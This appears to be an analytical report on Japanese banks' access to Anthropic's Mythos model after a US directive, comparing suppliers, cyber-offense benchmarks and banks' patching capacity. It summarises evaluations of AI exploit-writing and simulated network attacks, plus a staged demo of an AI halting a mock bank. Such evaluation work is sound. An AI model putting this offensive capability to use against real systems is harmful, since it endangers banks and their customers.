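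However, keeping the code in Japan would not protect the bank's access, because the June directive applied to foreign nationals anywhere. A Japanese engineer would have lost access to Mythos 5 even if it had been running on a server in Osaka.

### Was Japan cut off in June?

Japan received Mythos Preview on June 2. The directive named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said on the night of June 12 that all its other models would remain available. On that evidence, Japan should not have lost any access.

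On June 16, a reporter asked Katayama what the suspension would mean for Japan, whose government and banks were "currently" able to use the technology. She replied that "whether or not this process will be suspended" was not necessarily a major issue, since Japan was still setting up its testing environment. Her wording, in the Financial Services Agency's translation, leaves open whether anything had stopped. But by June 24 she said definitely that Mythos was "currently suspended", and that Bessent had told her it would be back shortly. Jiji Press' *3 Japan Megabanks Eligible to Use Google’s Advanced AI Tool* (2026) reported that the two had discussed advanced AI models online on June 22, and that Anthropic had suspended supply of its model.

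She seems unlikely to have used "Mythos" loosely for the whole family, as many reporters did. She had named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 correctly a week earlier, and on June 24 she was listing the tools that Japanese banks could choose from.

The Japanese institutions may instead have been using Mythos 5, or preparing to. Anthropic had offered it to existing users on June 9 as a cheaper upgrade. An institution that had barely begun testing might well have started with the newer model and lost it three days later. Both accounts would then be true. Anthropic might also have withheld Mythos Preview from its newest foreign partners as a precaution, though nobody involved has said so.

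Katayama's statement is good evidence that some Mythos service to Japan had stopped by June 24, but it does not establish that the service was Mythos Preview. Neither Anthropic, the US Treasury nor any Japanese bank seems to have said whether it was.

It is also unclear when Japan regained access. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* that Mythos 5 went back first to selected American organisations, and Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that Anthropic was restoring wider access on July 1. If Japan had lost Mythos 5, it probably got the model back on July 1 or later. If it had lost Mythos Preview, which never needed a licence, service could have resumed any day after Katayama spoke. Japanese officials do not seem to have announced a date for either model.

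### What the interruption cost

In the worst case, Japan lost Mythos Preview on June 12 after having it for ten days, then went without it for at least eleven days. Even then, the practical damage was probably small, because full-scale testing had not begun.

On June 16, Katayama compared two companies without naming them. "Company A" had suspended general availability because its safeguards were incomplete, which matches Anthropic and Fable 5. "Company B" was testing with Japan under a limited release, and was probably OpenAI. If so, at least some of the testing that she said had started early used OpenAI's model, which the directive did not cover. She thought Japan's best option was to ask for that testing to go much faster.

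June was therefore a mild test of the argument. A bank that loses Mythos can still process payments and keeps its list of discovered flaws and the patches it has installed, but it can no longer use Mythos to search for more flaws. That loss matters little in the second week of a trial, but it would matter a great deal if the bank had just changed its payment software or if criminals had just obtained a similar model.

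On June 18, with the directive in force, Masahiko Kato, president of Mizuho Bank and chair of the bankers' association, told reporters that banks might shut down services such as cash machines to protect customers' money. He was worried about attacks more sophisticated than banks had anticipated, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions*. He was not describing the loss of Mythos, but a bank that had just shut down its cash machines and was looking for the flaw would be in a bad position if it then lost Mythos, its best tool for finding it.

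Dependence could also deepen as the tools improve. According to the Financial Services Agency, when Katayama met OpenAI's Jason Kwon on May 29, they discussed AI that would both write and apply patches, work that human security specialists do now. If the service stopped, a bank that had let its own specialists go would lose the means to repair flaws as well as find them.

The period from June 26 to 30 is better evidence of unequal treatment than the shutdown of June 12. During those four days, more than 100 American organisations could use Mythos 5 again and Japanese ones could not, so a bank's access could depend on where it was headquartered. The shutdown is weaker evidence than Fujitsu's side of the argument suggests. 吳 is right that American export controls stopped the supply of Anthropic's newest model to Japan, but American customers lost it that night too.

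The Japanese government also lacked the information to decide whether to wait a few days or start again with another supplier. Katayama was still asking Washington for an explanation on June 16, according to ABC Color's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026).

### The other offers

Katayama later said that when she met Bessent on May 12, he described three models as frontier AI: Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a coming version of Google's Gemini. She recalled him saying that people using ordinary methods could not manage and patch software fast enough to keep pace with these models. By June 24, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each made some kind of offer to Japanese banks. Three other options were at least partly Japanese.

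| Offer | What it does | Data handling | Availability in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Finds flaws and builds exploits | Terms for Japan not public | Granted June 2; Katayama called "Mythos" suspended on June 24 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI) | Security work with a model Katayama described as similar in ability | Terms for Japan not public | Certain financial institutions, from May 29 |
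| CodeMender (Google) | Finds flaws, writes patches and automates the repair | Code can stay in Japan; no storage or training, according to Katayama | The three megabanks, from June 24 |
| SoftBank and OpenAI's project | "Defensive AI", with no published details | Unknown | In development in June |
| Fugu (Sakana AI) | Coordinates several existing models | Unknown | Launched in June |
| Five Japanese models | General office work for the government | Trial includes a Japanese-built cloud | Government trial |

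GPT-5.5-Cyber was the closest substitute for Mythos. On May 29 Katayama said that Britain's AI Security Institute had judged that GPT-5.5 had passed a certain threshold, though she assumed Mythos had some additional functions. Four days later, according to the Financial Services Agency, she called the two models' capabilities "comparable or similar", but she was repeating what others had said.

CodeMender covers more of the job because it repairs flaws as well as finding them. Google planned to release it worldwide at the end of July, so Japan's banks were getting it only about five weeks before everyone else. It also had the clearest data terms. But nobody seems to have published a comparison of the three tools on the same bank's systems, so it is unclear how much a bank would give up by switching.

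Much less is known about the SoftBank project. Katayama said on June 16 that SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, was involved in developing defensive AI in Japan with OpenAI, in which SoftBank has invested. The two companies already have a joint venture, SB OAI Japan, set up to deliver Crystal intelligence, an AI system for businesses. Katayama did not say whether the joint venture was responsible for the defensive work. A partly Japanese company might offer customers better terms on data, but if it relied on OpenAI's models, a US government order could still stop the service.

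Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, built Fugu, a system that matched Fable 5 on benchmarks by coordinating several existing models, which spared the company the expense of training a frontier model, according to Constantin (2026), in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*. Fugu depends less on any single model because it can in principle replace one that becomes unavailable, but it still depends on other developers. If its strongest models were American and Washington withdrew them all, Fugu would have only weaker models left to use.

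Japan's most independent option is GENAI, the government's AI service for its own staff, but it was not built to find software flaws. The draft plan describes GENAI as an embodiment of AI sovereignty. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes plans to test models from five Japanese companies, partly on SAKURA Cloud, the only Japanese-built service in the government's cloud programme. The agency wants these models because they suit Japanese vocabulary and cultural values. That is useful for drafting a ministry's letters, but it is little evidence that the models could find a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. No Japanese company appears to have trained its own model that can do what Mythos does.

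### Three companies, one government

Having three suppliers protects Japan well against losing one of them. If each company were unavailable for one month in ten, independently of the others, all three would be unavailable together in only one month in a thousand. But if the US government barred every foreign customer from all such models, Japan would lose access to all three on the same day, and a fourth American supplier would not help.

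The US government was already involved in more than one of these arrangements. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to Japan in coordination with the US government, and later limited its next model to vetted partners at the government's request. Katayama got news of when Mythos would return from Bessent. The US government could probably have made access to any of the three difficult, whatever the companies wanted.

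The June order, though, covered one company's models, and Japan could still turn to OpenAI. Having several suppliers protected against the kind of interruption that happened. Whether that is enough depends on how likely a broader ban is, and the June order, which Washington withdrew after eighteen days, is weak evidence either way.

Some in the ruling party doubted that Japan could defend itself without American companies. "We must involve Big Tech," Masaaki Taira said in an interview in Jiji Press' *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"* (2026). He had a practical point, because much of the software that Japanese offices and banks run belongs to those companies, and only they can issue official patches for it. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the plan the Cabinet adopted in July also calls for working with foreign agencies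 and AI developers to strengthen Japan's cyber defences. This is compatible with reducing dependence on foreign suppliers only because the plan objects to "excessive" dependence, which leaves ministers a lot of room to decide how much is acceptable.

The draft proposed countering American control by increasing Japan's bargaining power. Japan would become "more indispensable than ever" in semiconductors, equipment and materials, so that other countries would have more to lose by cutting it off. Japan was already important to the chip supply chain in June, but the order did not exempt its citizens.

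Cooperation with other countries offers no quick replacement for Mythos either. Takaichi and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, agreed in July to work together on data centres and semiconductors, and Japan held its first high-level AI talks with France in June, the South China Morning Post reported. Those efforts might give Japan more places to run a model, but its banks would still need a sufficiently capable one.

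An open-weight model is the safest protection against losing access, because a bank that has downloaded one can keep running it on its own machines whatever any government decides. The bank's source code can also stay on those machines. The draft plan calls for such models to be part of Japan's AI industry, but the strongest ones for security work have been Chinese, and Katayama said on June 24 that Japan would need to consider the risk of misuse if Chinese open-source products emerged. A bank could keep a Chinese model in reserve in case of an American ban. But Chinese models have so far done worse than the leading American ones in security tests, so a bank relying on one alone might miss flaws that Mythos could find.

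## Whether the model helps defenders more than attackers

A Japanese bank wants Mythos because it may find flaws that other models miss, and a thief would want it for the same reason. Supporters of early access expect the bank to gain more than a thief would if the bank starts first. The American officials who wanted to keep the model in the United States worried about what a thief could do before banks finished their repairs. Critics of dependence on Mythos have less reason to fear losing it if other models protect a bank about as well.

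Most of the relevant tests measure attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) brought together about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, or standard tests, only one of which was designed to measure defence. Most of the evidence on defence therefore comes from counts of the flaws Mythos's users have found.

### Tests of attack

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a set of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an older version of the Firefox browser, and asked it to turn them into working exploits. It succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. The researchers say in a footnote that the test left out Firefox's sandbox, which keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have to get past the sandbox too.

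University researchers designed two harder tests. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and keeps V8's own sandbox on. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws in V8, Linux and other open-source software, with a two-hour limit and many protections off. Both provide information about the flaw in advance, so they measure only how well the model can exploit it. Anthropic ran its models on both tests, and ExploitBench's designers then verified the results, according to Cheng and colleagues.

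Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests. One, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring it to taking it over. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", involves the kind of system that controls industrial machinery.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Other models | Who ran it |
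|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox exploits | 181 of 250 attempts | Opus 4.6: 2 of 250 | Anthropic |
| ExploitBench | Full control with 21 of 41 flaws | Best other result: 2 of 41, with special software | Anthropic; designers verified |
| ExploitGym | 157 of 898 flaws | Opus 4.6: 15 | Anthropic |
| The Last Ones, early version of Mythos | 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-5.5: 2 of 10 | AI Security Institute |
| The Last Ones, version given to partners | 6 of 10 attempts | GPT-5.5: 2 of 10 | AI Security Institute |
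| Cooling Tower, version given to partners | 3 of 10 attempts | No other model succeeded | AI Security Institute |

Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore concludes only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained entry to the network. It does not establish whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one. Megabanks employ staff to detect intruders, so an attack that worked in the simulation might be stopped there.

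### Was GPT-5.5 just as good?

At the end of April the institute published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On its expert-level tasks, which are short hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute had earlier given Mythos 73%, perhaps with different tasks or scoring, so the three-point gap between the models means little.

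On May 13, the day after Bessent's promise to Katayama, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already on general release. The post added that a smaller, cheaper model did just as well when its user gave it more guidance. If that was right, keeping Mythos from the public did very little to limit attackers.

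The institute published new results the same day, and this time Mythos was clearly ahead. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) took the new results as a sign that the model had gained abilities since its launch. Epoch AI's simpler explanation is that some of the first tests used an early development version, which really was about as good as GPT-5.5. Glasswing's partners had been using a much stronger version since April 7, and the institute had now tested that one.

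Epoch AI combined the benchmarks into a single index and estimated that the partners' version of Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in AI hacking skill (range three to thirteen), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (one to five). These ranges are wide, but the newer tests of exploit-writing also favour Mythos by a large margin.

The institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster estimate by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

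Katayama's remark in June that the two models were "comparable or similar" was therefore out of date as a description of their ability to carry out attacks. It may still have been fair for a bank that mainly wants to find flaws, because Mythos's clearest lead is in exploiting them.

### The 10,000 flaws

Anthropic announced on May 22 that its roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

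The partners counted these flaws themselves, and Anthropic's announcement does not explain how they confirmed them. Anthropic's separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects is better evidence, because outsiders checked part of it. That search turned up 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 of those rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them.

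If the model also rated the partners' 10,000 flaws without anyone checking, and its ratings were confirmed at the same rate, about 6,200 would still count as serious, which is a large number to find in a few weeks. Carlini and colleagues reported better agreement in April, with contractors giving exactly the same severity as the model in 89% of 198 reports. The later sample is much larger and probably the better guide.

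Neither count shows how many of these flaws an older model would have missed. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 262% more serious flaws in May than the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free usage, and an older model might also have found far more flaws with that much spent on running it. The start-up AISLE says some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, but recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one, so this only modestly supports that possibility.

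Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than earlier tools. But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. A bank's old payment system, which few outsiders have ever examined, probably has many more undiscovered flaws.

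Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had a very different experience. It fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found, compared with 22 from an earlier round with Opus 4.6, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla's Bobby Holley said that an elite human researcher could have found every one of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. He saw this as good news because it suggested that the supply of flaws was finite and defenders could eventually find them all. That would also require programmers to add new flaws more slowly than defenders find them.

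Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview may be as good as an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at it. The newer model improves on them less in finding flaws than in avoiding false alarms and judging severity. Both improvements save a bank's specialists time, which matters because Anthropic now considers checking and repairing flaws a bigger obstacle than finding them.

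### Katayama's 70 percent

On May 18 Katayama told reporters in Paris that American companies had identified an ability to "detect vulnerabilities with a probability exceeding 70 percent". She gave no source for the figure, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript. A banker could easily have taken this to mean that Mythos would find seven of every ten flaws in the bank's software.

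It is very unlikely that anyone had measured what share of software flaws the model detects. To calculate that share, a researcher has to know how many flaws the software contains, and nobody knows this for real software. Researchers can instead test models on programs with known flaws, but in June Epoch AI knew of no benchmark still hard enough to measure how well the best models find flaws in source code.

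Several published figures are slightly above 70%, and they all measure success at attacking. The most likely source of Katayama's figure is Anthropic's Firefox test, which had 181 successes in 250 attempts (72.4%), because she attributed the figure to American companies. The AI Security Institute's 73% for hacking puzzles is also close. NYU Tandon's *Anthropic's New AI "Mythos" Achieves 70% Success Rate in Cyberattack Tests* describes an article with a similar number in Japan's leading financial daily, which quoted an NYU Tandon professor. Katayama, or whoever briefed her, probably mistook an exploit success rate for a detection rate, although the English transcript is a provisional translation and may have added to the confusion.

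In the Firefox test, the researchers gave Mythos Preview the crashes, so it did not have to detect anything. In another test, it had to find the flaws itself. Anthropic ran it on about a thousand open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 points where a program takes in data. It caused 595 crashes of the milder kinds and took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Opus 4.6 did not take complete control of any. Many of the 7,000 points may have had no flaw to find, so these numbers are not a detection rate either, but they better show how the model performs when it isn't given the flaws.

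Six days before Katayama spoke, the Nikkei column *AI「アラート地獄」に落ちるな ミュトスで見えた新サイバー防衛* (須藤, 2026) described information about Mythos's abilities as fragmentary and suggested that secrecy was making the threat seem larger. It still concluded that defenders had to use AI themselves.

### One flaw against all of them

An attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw, while a bank has to worry about all of them, but the bank can search its own software first. Suppose its payment system has 16 serious flaws, and each search with Mythos finds half of those that remain. After one round of search and repair, eight are left, and an attacker with the same model would find about four of them. After four rounds, one is left, and the attacker has an even chance of finding it.

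Some real flaws are harder to find than others. If the bank and the thief use the same model, the flaws the bank keeps missing are likely to be ones the thief misses too, which helps the bank. A thief with a different model might find different flaws, so Japanese banks have good reason to try several companies' tools instead of choosing one.

The attacker's advantage is also smaller than the saying that an attacker needs just one flaw implies. Mythos Preview's most impressive attacks combined several flaws, and repairing any one of them may be enough to stop such an attack. A sandbox or an alert security team can also stop an attack, even if the bank never finds the flaws.

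A bank also has an advantage over outsiders because it has the source code of the programs it wrote and knows how its systems connect. Having the source code is less of an advantage than it used to be, because Mythos Preview can also work on finished programs without it. It is no advantage for open-source software, which anyone can read, and the bank may not have the source code for products it bought from vendors.

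False alarms are a bigger problem for a bank than for an attacker, because the attacker can try the model's suggestions until one works, while the bank has to check every report in case it is serious. The security company Tenable had eleven specialists test Mythos Preview for a month, and stresses in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that more findings do not automatically mean more risk. Mythos's skill at attacking is useful here, because a working demonstration proves that a flaw is real, so an engineer doesn't have to confirm it.

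Attackers gain most once a flaw becomes public. Anthropic gave three of its models 50 attempts to trigger each of 18 flaws that already had fixes, and Mythos Preview succeeded much more consistently than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Because attackers can work from the patch, a bank that is slow to install it loses much of the benefit of having Mythos first. Old systems that nobody maintains are even more exposed, because they may never get a patch.

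In April, Digital Today reported a view it traced to Drew Breunig, who works in the IT industry, that defenders can protect a system only by spending more on AI than attackers do. Prices so far suggest that both sides can afford a serious search for flaws. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost Anthropic less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. At these prices, a megabank can easily outspend most criminals, but a small cooperative lender may not be able to. Defenders can also share the cost, because a patch from the software's maker protects everyone who installs it.

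Carlini and colleagues base their long-run optimism about defenders on the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared, but they are now a standard way of protecting open-source software. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a fuzzer does not write exploits for the crashes it finds. The better argument for defenders is that developers can use models like Mythos to remove flaws from new code before they release it, while outside attackers cannot yet search it.

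Justin Cappos, the professor in NYU Tandon's notice, was more worried about the near future. He approved of the limited release because he thought autonomous AI was speeding up attacks faster than people could patch flaws. The two views are compatible, because Mythos helps defenders more while vetted organisations have it and criminals have nothing as good, provided the defenders act on what it finds. As similar models spread, the advantage moves to whichever side is quicker, which may well be the attacker when the target is a bank with old systems.

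### Use outside the tests

The clearest confirmed case of unauthorised use remains the April breach by members of a private forum, who had not used the model for cyberattacks by the time the breach became public. American officials suspect that a group linked to China also used the model, but they have published no evidence of this.

Most criminals did not need a model like Mythos in the spring. ThaiCERT's *Japan’s Financial Sector on Alert Over Mythos, Fears Advanced Vulnerability Discovery Capabilities* (2026) reports that some security experts believed that most real attacks still relied on leaked passwords and on tricking people, and that fears about Mythos might be overstated. Experts at Proofpoint and Sublime Security advised banks to strengthen their existing defences and patch promptly instead of concentrating on one model. This advice is sensible, though it also suits their business,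 since both companies sell protection against malicious email.

An incident at one of Glasswing's partner banks fits their description. Criminals broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to set up a $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview helped the bank notice the fraud and stop the payment. The company did not name the bank or explain what the model had done, so the case is hard to evaluate. But it suggests that a bank can use Mythos to stop fraud as well as to find software flaws.

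By June, sceptics also argued that GPT-5.5 had been on general release for weeks without causing a disaster. This is weak evidence that Mythos would have been safe to release, because GPT-5.5 was worse at writing exploits and a careful intruder can stay hidden for months. Epoch AI expected that if Mythos's abilities became widely available, everyone would have to patch much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

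The sceptics' argument also covers only the first weeks after GPT-5.5's release. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 completed some simulated multi-stage attacks in October, but this is not evidence of how often criminals were using AI by then.

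## Whether banks can repair flaws as fast as AI finds them

Finding a flaw early helps a bank only if it repairs the flaw before criminals can exploit it. A bank that repairs slowly could still have many unrepaired flaws when criminals get a model like Mythos, and its months of early access would have helped it little.

### One repair, step by step

In the earlier example of a payment app that accepts a transfer of minus 100,000 yen, Mythos could read the app's code, notice the missing check and prove the flaw by making a negative transfer on a test copy. AI probably saves the most time at this stage. In early company trials, Mythos found about five times as many critical flaws as existing scanners, but it cost so much that companies had to rethink their budgets, as Chang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos finds far more vulnerabilities but drives sharply higher scanning costs*.

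The bank's specialists still have to confirm the flaw. When they see a test balance rise by 100,000 yen, they are quickly convinced that it is real. They take longer to decide how urgent it is, because they need to know whether the live app runs the same code and whether some other check would stop a thief.

Next, someone has to tell whoever maintains the software about the flaw. If the bank owns the app, it can tell only its own contractor. If the app is a product that many banks buy, the bank reports the flaw to the maker. However quickly Mythos found the flaw, the bank then has to wait while the maker keeps it secret and prepares a patch for every version in use.

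The patch may be a single line of code that rejects any amount below one yen. The Next Web reported that Glasswing's partners can use Mythos to draft repairs, so AI also saves time in writing patches.

Testing the patch is harder to speed up. Suppose clerks cancel mistaken payments by entering the same transfer again with a minus sign. A patch that rejects negative amounts to stop a thief would also block every cancellation. The bank needs to find this problem before its customers do, so it tests the new version on refunds, salary payments and transfers to other banks. An AI model can write many of these tests, but it may leave out the clerks' cancellations because the practice appears nowhere in the code.

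Engineers then install the patch, often at night or on a holiday, when few people use the system, and stand ready to restore the old version if something breaks. A better AI model does not increase the number of these quiet periods.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose a bank and its contractors can repair 20 flaws a week and normally learn of 15, so no backlog builds up. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The bank then spends ten weeks searching its old code with Mythos and learns of 60 flaws a week. By the end it has found 600, repaired 200 and has 400 waiting. New flaws then fall back to 15 a week, so the team can clear only five old ones a week and needs another 80 weeks to finish.

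| Repairs per week | Flaws waiting after ten weeks | Further weeks to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 80 |
| 30 | 300 | 20 |
| 40 | 200 | 8 |

Doubling the team cuts the wait to a tenth, because the original team spent most of its time on new flaws. In practice the gain would be smaller, since extra engineers first have to learn the bank's systems.

Bank of America added 1,000 outside contractors to its 3,000 security staff to deal with flaws that Mythos and other AI models had found, according to Kobie (2026), in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in one quarter on repairing software and complying with money-laundering rules. He did not give a separate figure for the repairs.

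### Is it worth finding flaws that must wait?

In the example, the smallest team finishes its repairs 90 weeks after the search begins, and the largest finishes after 18. Anthropic expected rivals to catch up with Mythos in roughly 26 to 52 weeks. The largest team would finish before then, but the smallest would still have hundreds of flaws to repair.

The smallest team would still be safer than if it had never searched, provided it repaired the worst flaws first. If five of the 60 flaws it found each week were serious, it could repair those within the week and leave the rest. It could also guard against a known flaw without repairing it, for example by switching off the part of the app that contained it. And the bank could search one system at a time, so that it found flaws only as fast as it could deal with them.

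Banks cannot control how many flaws other people find. The public US database of vulnerabilities had listed 57,908 by the end of August, more than in the whole of 2025 (北山, 2026, *銀行システム｢停止前夜｣*). Japanese banks have to install patches for those that affect them, with or without Mythos. Refusing them the model would spare them only the work of fixing the flaws it finds in their own code, which nobody else is likely to fix.

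Slow repair is therefore a weak reason to withhold Mythos from a bank, though it is a good reason not to expect too much from the model. A bank with no engineers to spare would probably gain more from hiring more of them than from getting a better model.

### The April meeting and the working group

Katayama said at the first meeting, on April 24, that it was more important than ever to shorten the time between learning of a vulnerability and patching it, according to the Financial Services Agency. Her audience included the presidents and cybersecurity chiefs of the three megabanks, the governor of the Bank of Japan, the chief executive of the Japan Exchange Group, which owns the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and an official from the National Cybersecurity Office.

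The participant list in the agency's May newsletter includes nobody from a technology company. Katayama told reporters afterwards that the IT industry would have to join, since it would distribute the patches and do much of the work. She set no deadline for the working group she had proposed, because something more powerful than Mythos might appear at any time.

The group first met on May 14, under Mizuho's chief information security officer, Osamu Terai. It was to discuss what to do when someone finds a vulnerability, how to defend against attacks and what to do if the defences fail, as Okasaka reported in *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats*. The FSA was also considering sharing information with the United States and other countries.

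This time the technology companies outnumbered the financial ones. The Financial Services Agency's *Working Group under the “Public-Private Coordination Meeting”* (2026) lists twelve technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, NTT Data, Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC. The six financial companies were the megabanks, Seven Bank, Rakuten Bank and the Japan Exchange Group. Regional banks, cooperative lenders, insurers and brokers took part only through their industry associations.

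### The request of May 22

Eight days after the first meeting, the FSA and the Bank of Japan sent the group's recommendations to financial institutions. The document is a request and sets no penalties, although Global Finance called it an emergency directive. Banks still have reason to follow it because it comes from their regulator, and four senior FSA officials and an executive director of the Bank of Japan put their names to the Japanese original. They suggested about a month for nine measures, which the FSA's *Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions* (2026) sets out in English.

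| Measure | What the authorities asked institutions to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Management | Treat frontier AI as a concern for the whole company, with top executives directly involved in planning, checking progress and providing money and staff |
| 2. Priorities | Decide which services and systems to protect first, especially those open to the internet, such as online banking |
| 3. Overdue maintenance | Record what software the priority systems run, close unused network connections, remove unneeded administrator accounts, install overdue patches and replace products whose makers no longer support them |
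| 4. Staff | Consider moving people from other IT teams to patching, find enough people to judge which flaws are urgent, and check that vendors have enough staff too |
| 5. Vendor contracts | Confirm that contracts cover patching, including at night and on holidays, and prepare for vendors to run short of staff |
| 6. Patching by risk | Repair the most dangerous flaws first and consider testing patches less |
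| 7. Other defences | Block attacks on flaws that they cannot patch in time, and make it harder for an intruder to move through the network |
| 8. Suspension | Prepare for attacks that stop services, and set rules for when to suspend services themselves |
| 9. Cooperation | Share information and methods with other institutions, for example through Financials ISAC Japan, the industry's cybersecurity network |

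The authorities assumed that banks would fall behind. They wrote that a large increase in IT staff was unrealistic in the short term and that a bank might be unable to repair every flaw, even in its priority systems.

Banks have often decided which flaws to repair first by using a standard severity score from 0 to 10, but the authorities warned that attackers increasingly use flaws with low scores. Mythos makes this problem worse because it can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. A bank that repairs the highest-scoring flaws first could leave open the flaws used in such an attack. The authorities asked banks to consider instead how likely each flaw was to cause harm in their own systems.

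The authorities acknowledged that testing less means faster patches but more breakdowns, and they wanted top executives to understand this. At the bank with the minus-sign flaw, a shorter test might allow a fix on Tuesday but leave clerks unable to cancel a payment on Wednesday. That is better than letting thieves empty accounts, but it may be worse than leaving the flaw in place if nobody is likely to exploit it.

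A "virtual patch" can give a bank time to test a repair properly. The bank leaves the app unchanged and puts a filter in front of it to block any request for a negative amount. The filter protects only the route it sits on, so a thief who reaches the payment software from a computer inside the bank bypasses it. A slightly different attack may also get through.

The authorities described all this as first aid and wanted banks to automate how they handle vulnerabilities in the longer term. They also cited the AI Security Institute's finding that nobody had yet established whether frontier AI could break into well-defended systems, so ordinary precautions still mattered. 柏村 (2026) of the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute similarly argued in *金融機関は AI 攻撃を AI で防げるのか* that banks should respond faster instead of fearing AI too much.

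### Old systems and outside vendors

The on-premises systems that Katayama mentioned in June make patching more work. A cloud company can often repair a program once for all the customers it runs it for, while a bank with its own machines has to arrange the installation itself. Old machines may also run software whose maker no longer issues patches.

Many Japanese institutions also pay vendors to maintain and operate their systems. A bank can therefore know what is wrong but have no employee who can fix it. If its vendor contract does not cover emergency work on a Sunday, it may have to wait until Monday. Mythos could shorten the search for flaws from weeks to hours, but the repair time would still depend on the contract.

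Vendors serve many banks, so a flaw in a widely used program may send all those banks to the same few companies at once. The authorities asked banks to check that their vendors could cope with this and to decide in advance which patches could wait. The bank in the backlog example could double its team by hiring, but if every bank tried to hire from the same vendors, most would be unable to do so.

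Some institutions share a system that one provider runs. This can help small banks, since one repair protects everyone on the system. But a bad patch can also cause trouble at all of them, and no single bank can easily decide to switch the system off. The authorities wanted the users and the provider to agree beforehand on who was responsible for what.

The cost falls heavily on small banks. Some estimate that all these defences will cost hundreds of billions of yen, which could push regional banks into mergers (髙岡, 2026, *危険すぎるAI｢ミュトス｣登場で金融庁がシステム停止も認める方針転換！*).

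### Stopping a service on purpose

The eighth measure attracted the most attention because Japanese banks had long followed a rule never to stop their systems. The working group was already discussing a deliberate shutdown at its May 20 meeting, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Financial System Shutdown in Mythos Attack*. The members imagined an attacker using Mythos to find far more flaws than a bank could patch.

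Under the English version of the final text, top executives should consider "proactive suspension" of priority services as a contingency option. The Japanese version is narrower and refers to cases in which a bank has no choice but to suspend them. Each bank was to write down beforehand what would trigger a suspension, who would carry it out and how the bank would inform customers.

A regional bank executive from the Hokuriku area complained to 髙岡 that the authorities had always said "never stop" and were now suddenly saying that stopping was fine. The complaint is understandable, because customers who find the cash machines switched off may conclude that the bank is in trouble, and Katayama's main worry about cyberattacks was that they would destroy public confidence.

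The argument for stopping a bank's services is that an attack can move faster than any repair. In a TBS report broadcast with Bloomberg in August, the security firm GMO Flatt Security told an AI to halt an imaginary bank's operations. Starting from a branch computer, the AI found a way into the head office and locked a computer there within minutes. No bank could test and install a patch in that time, though a staged demonstration is no evidence that a real megabank would fall as easily. Terai told TBS that banks may need to stop a service, make it safe and then restart it. A month later, in an interview for *顧客を守るために｢銀行システム｣を止める日が来る* (北山, 2026), he described a temporary halt as the last resort for protecting customers.

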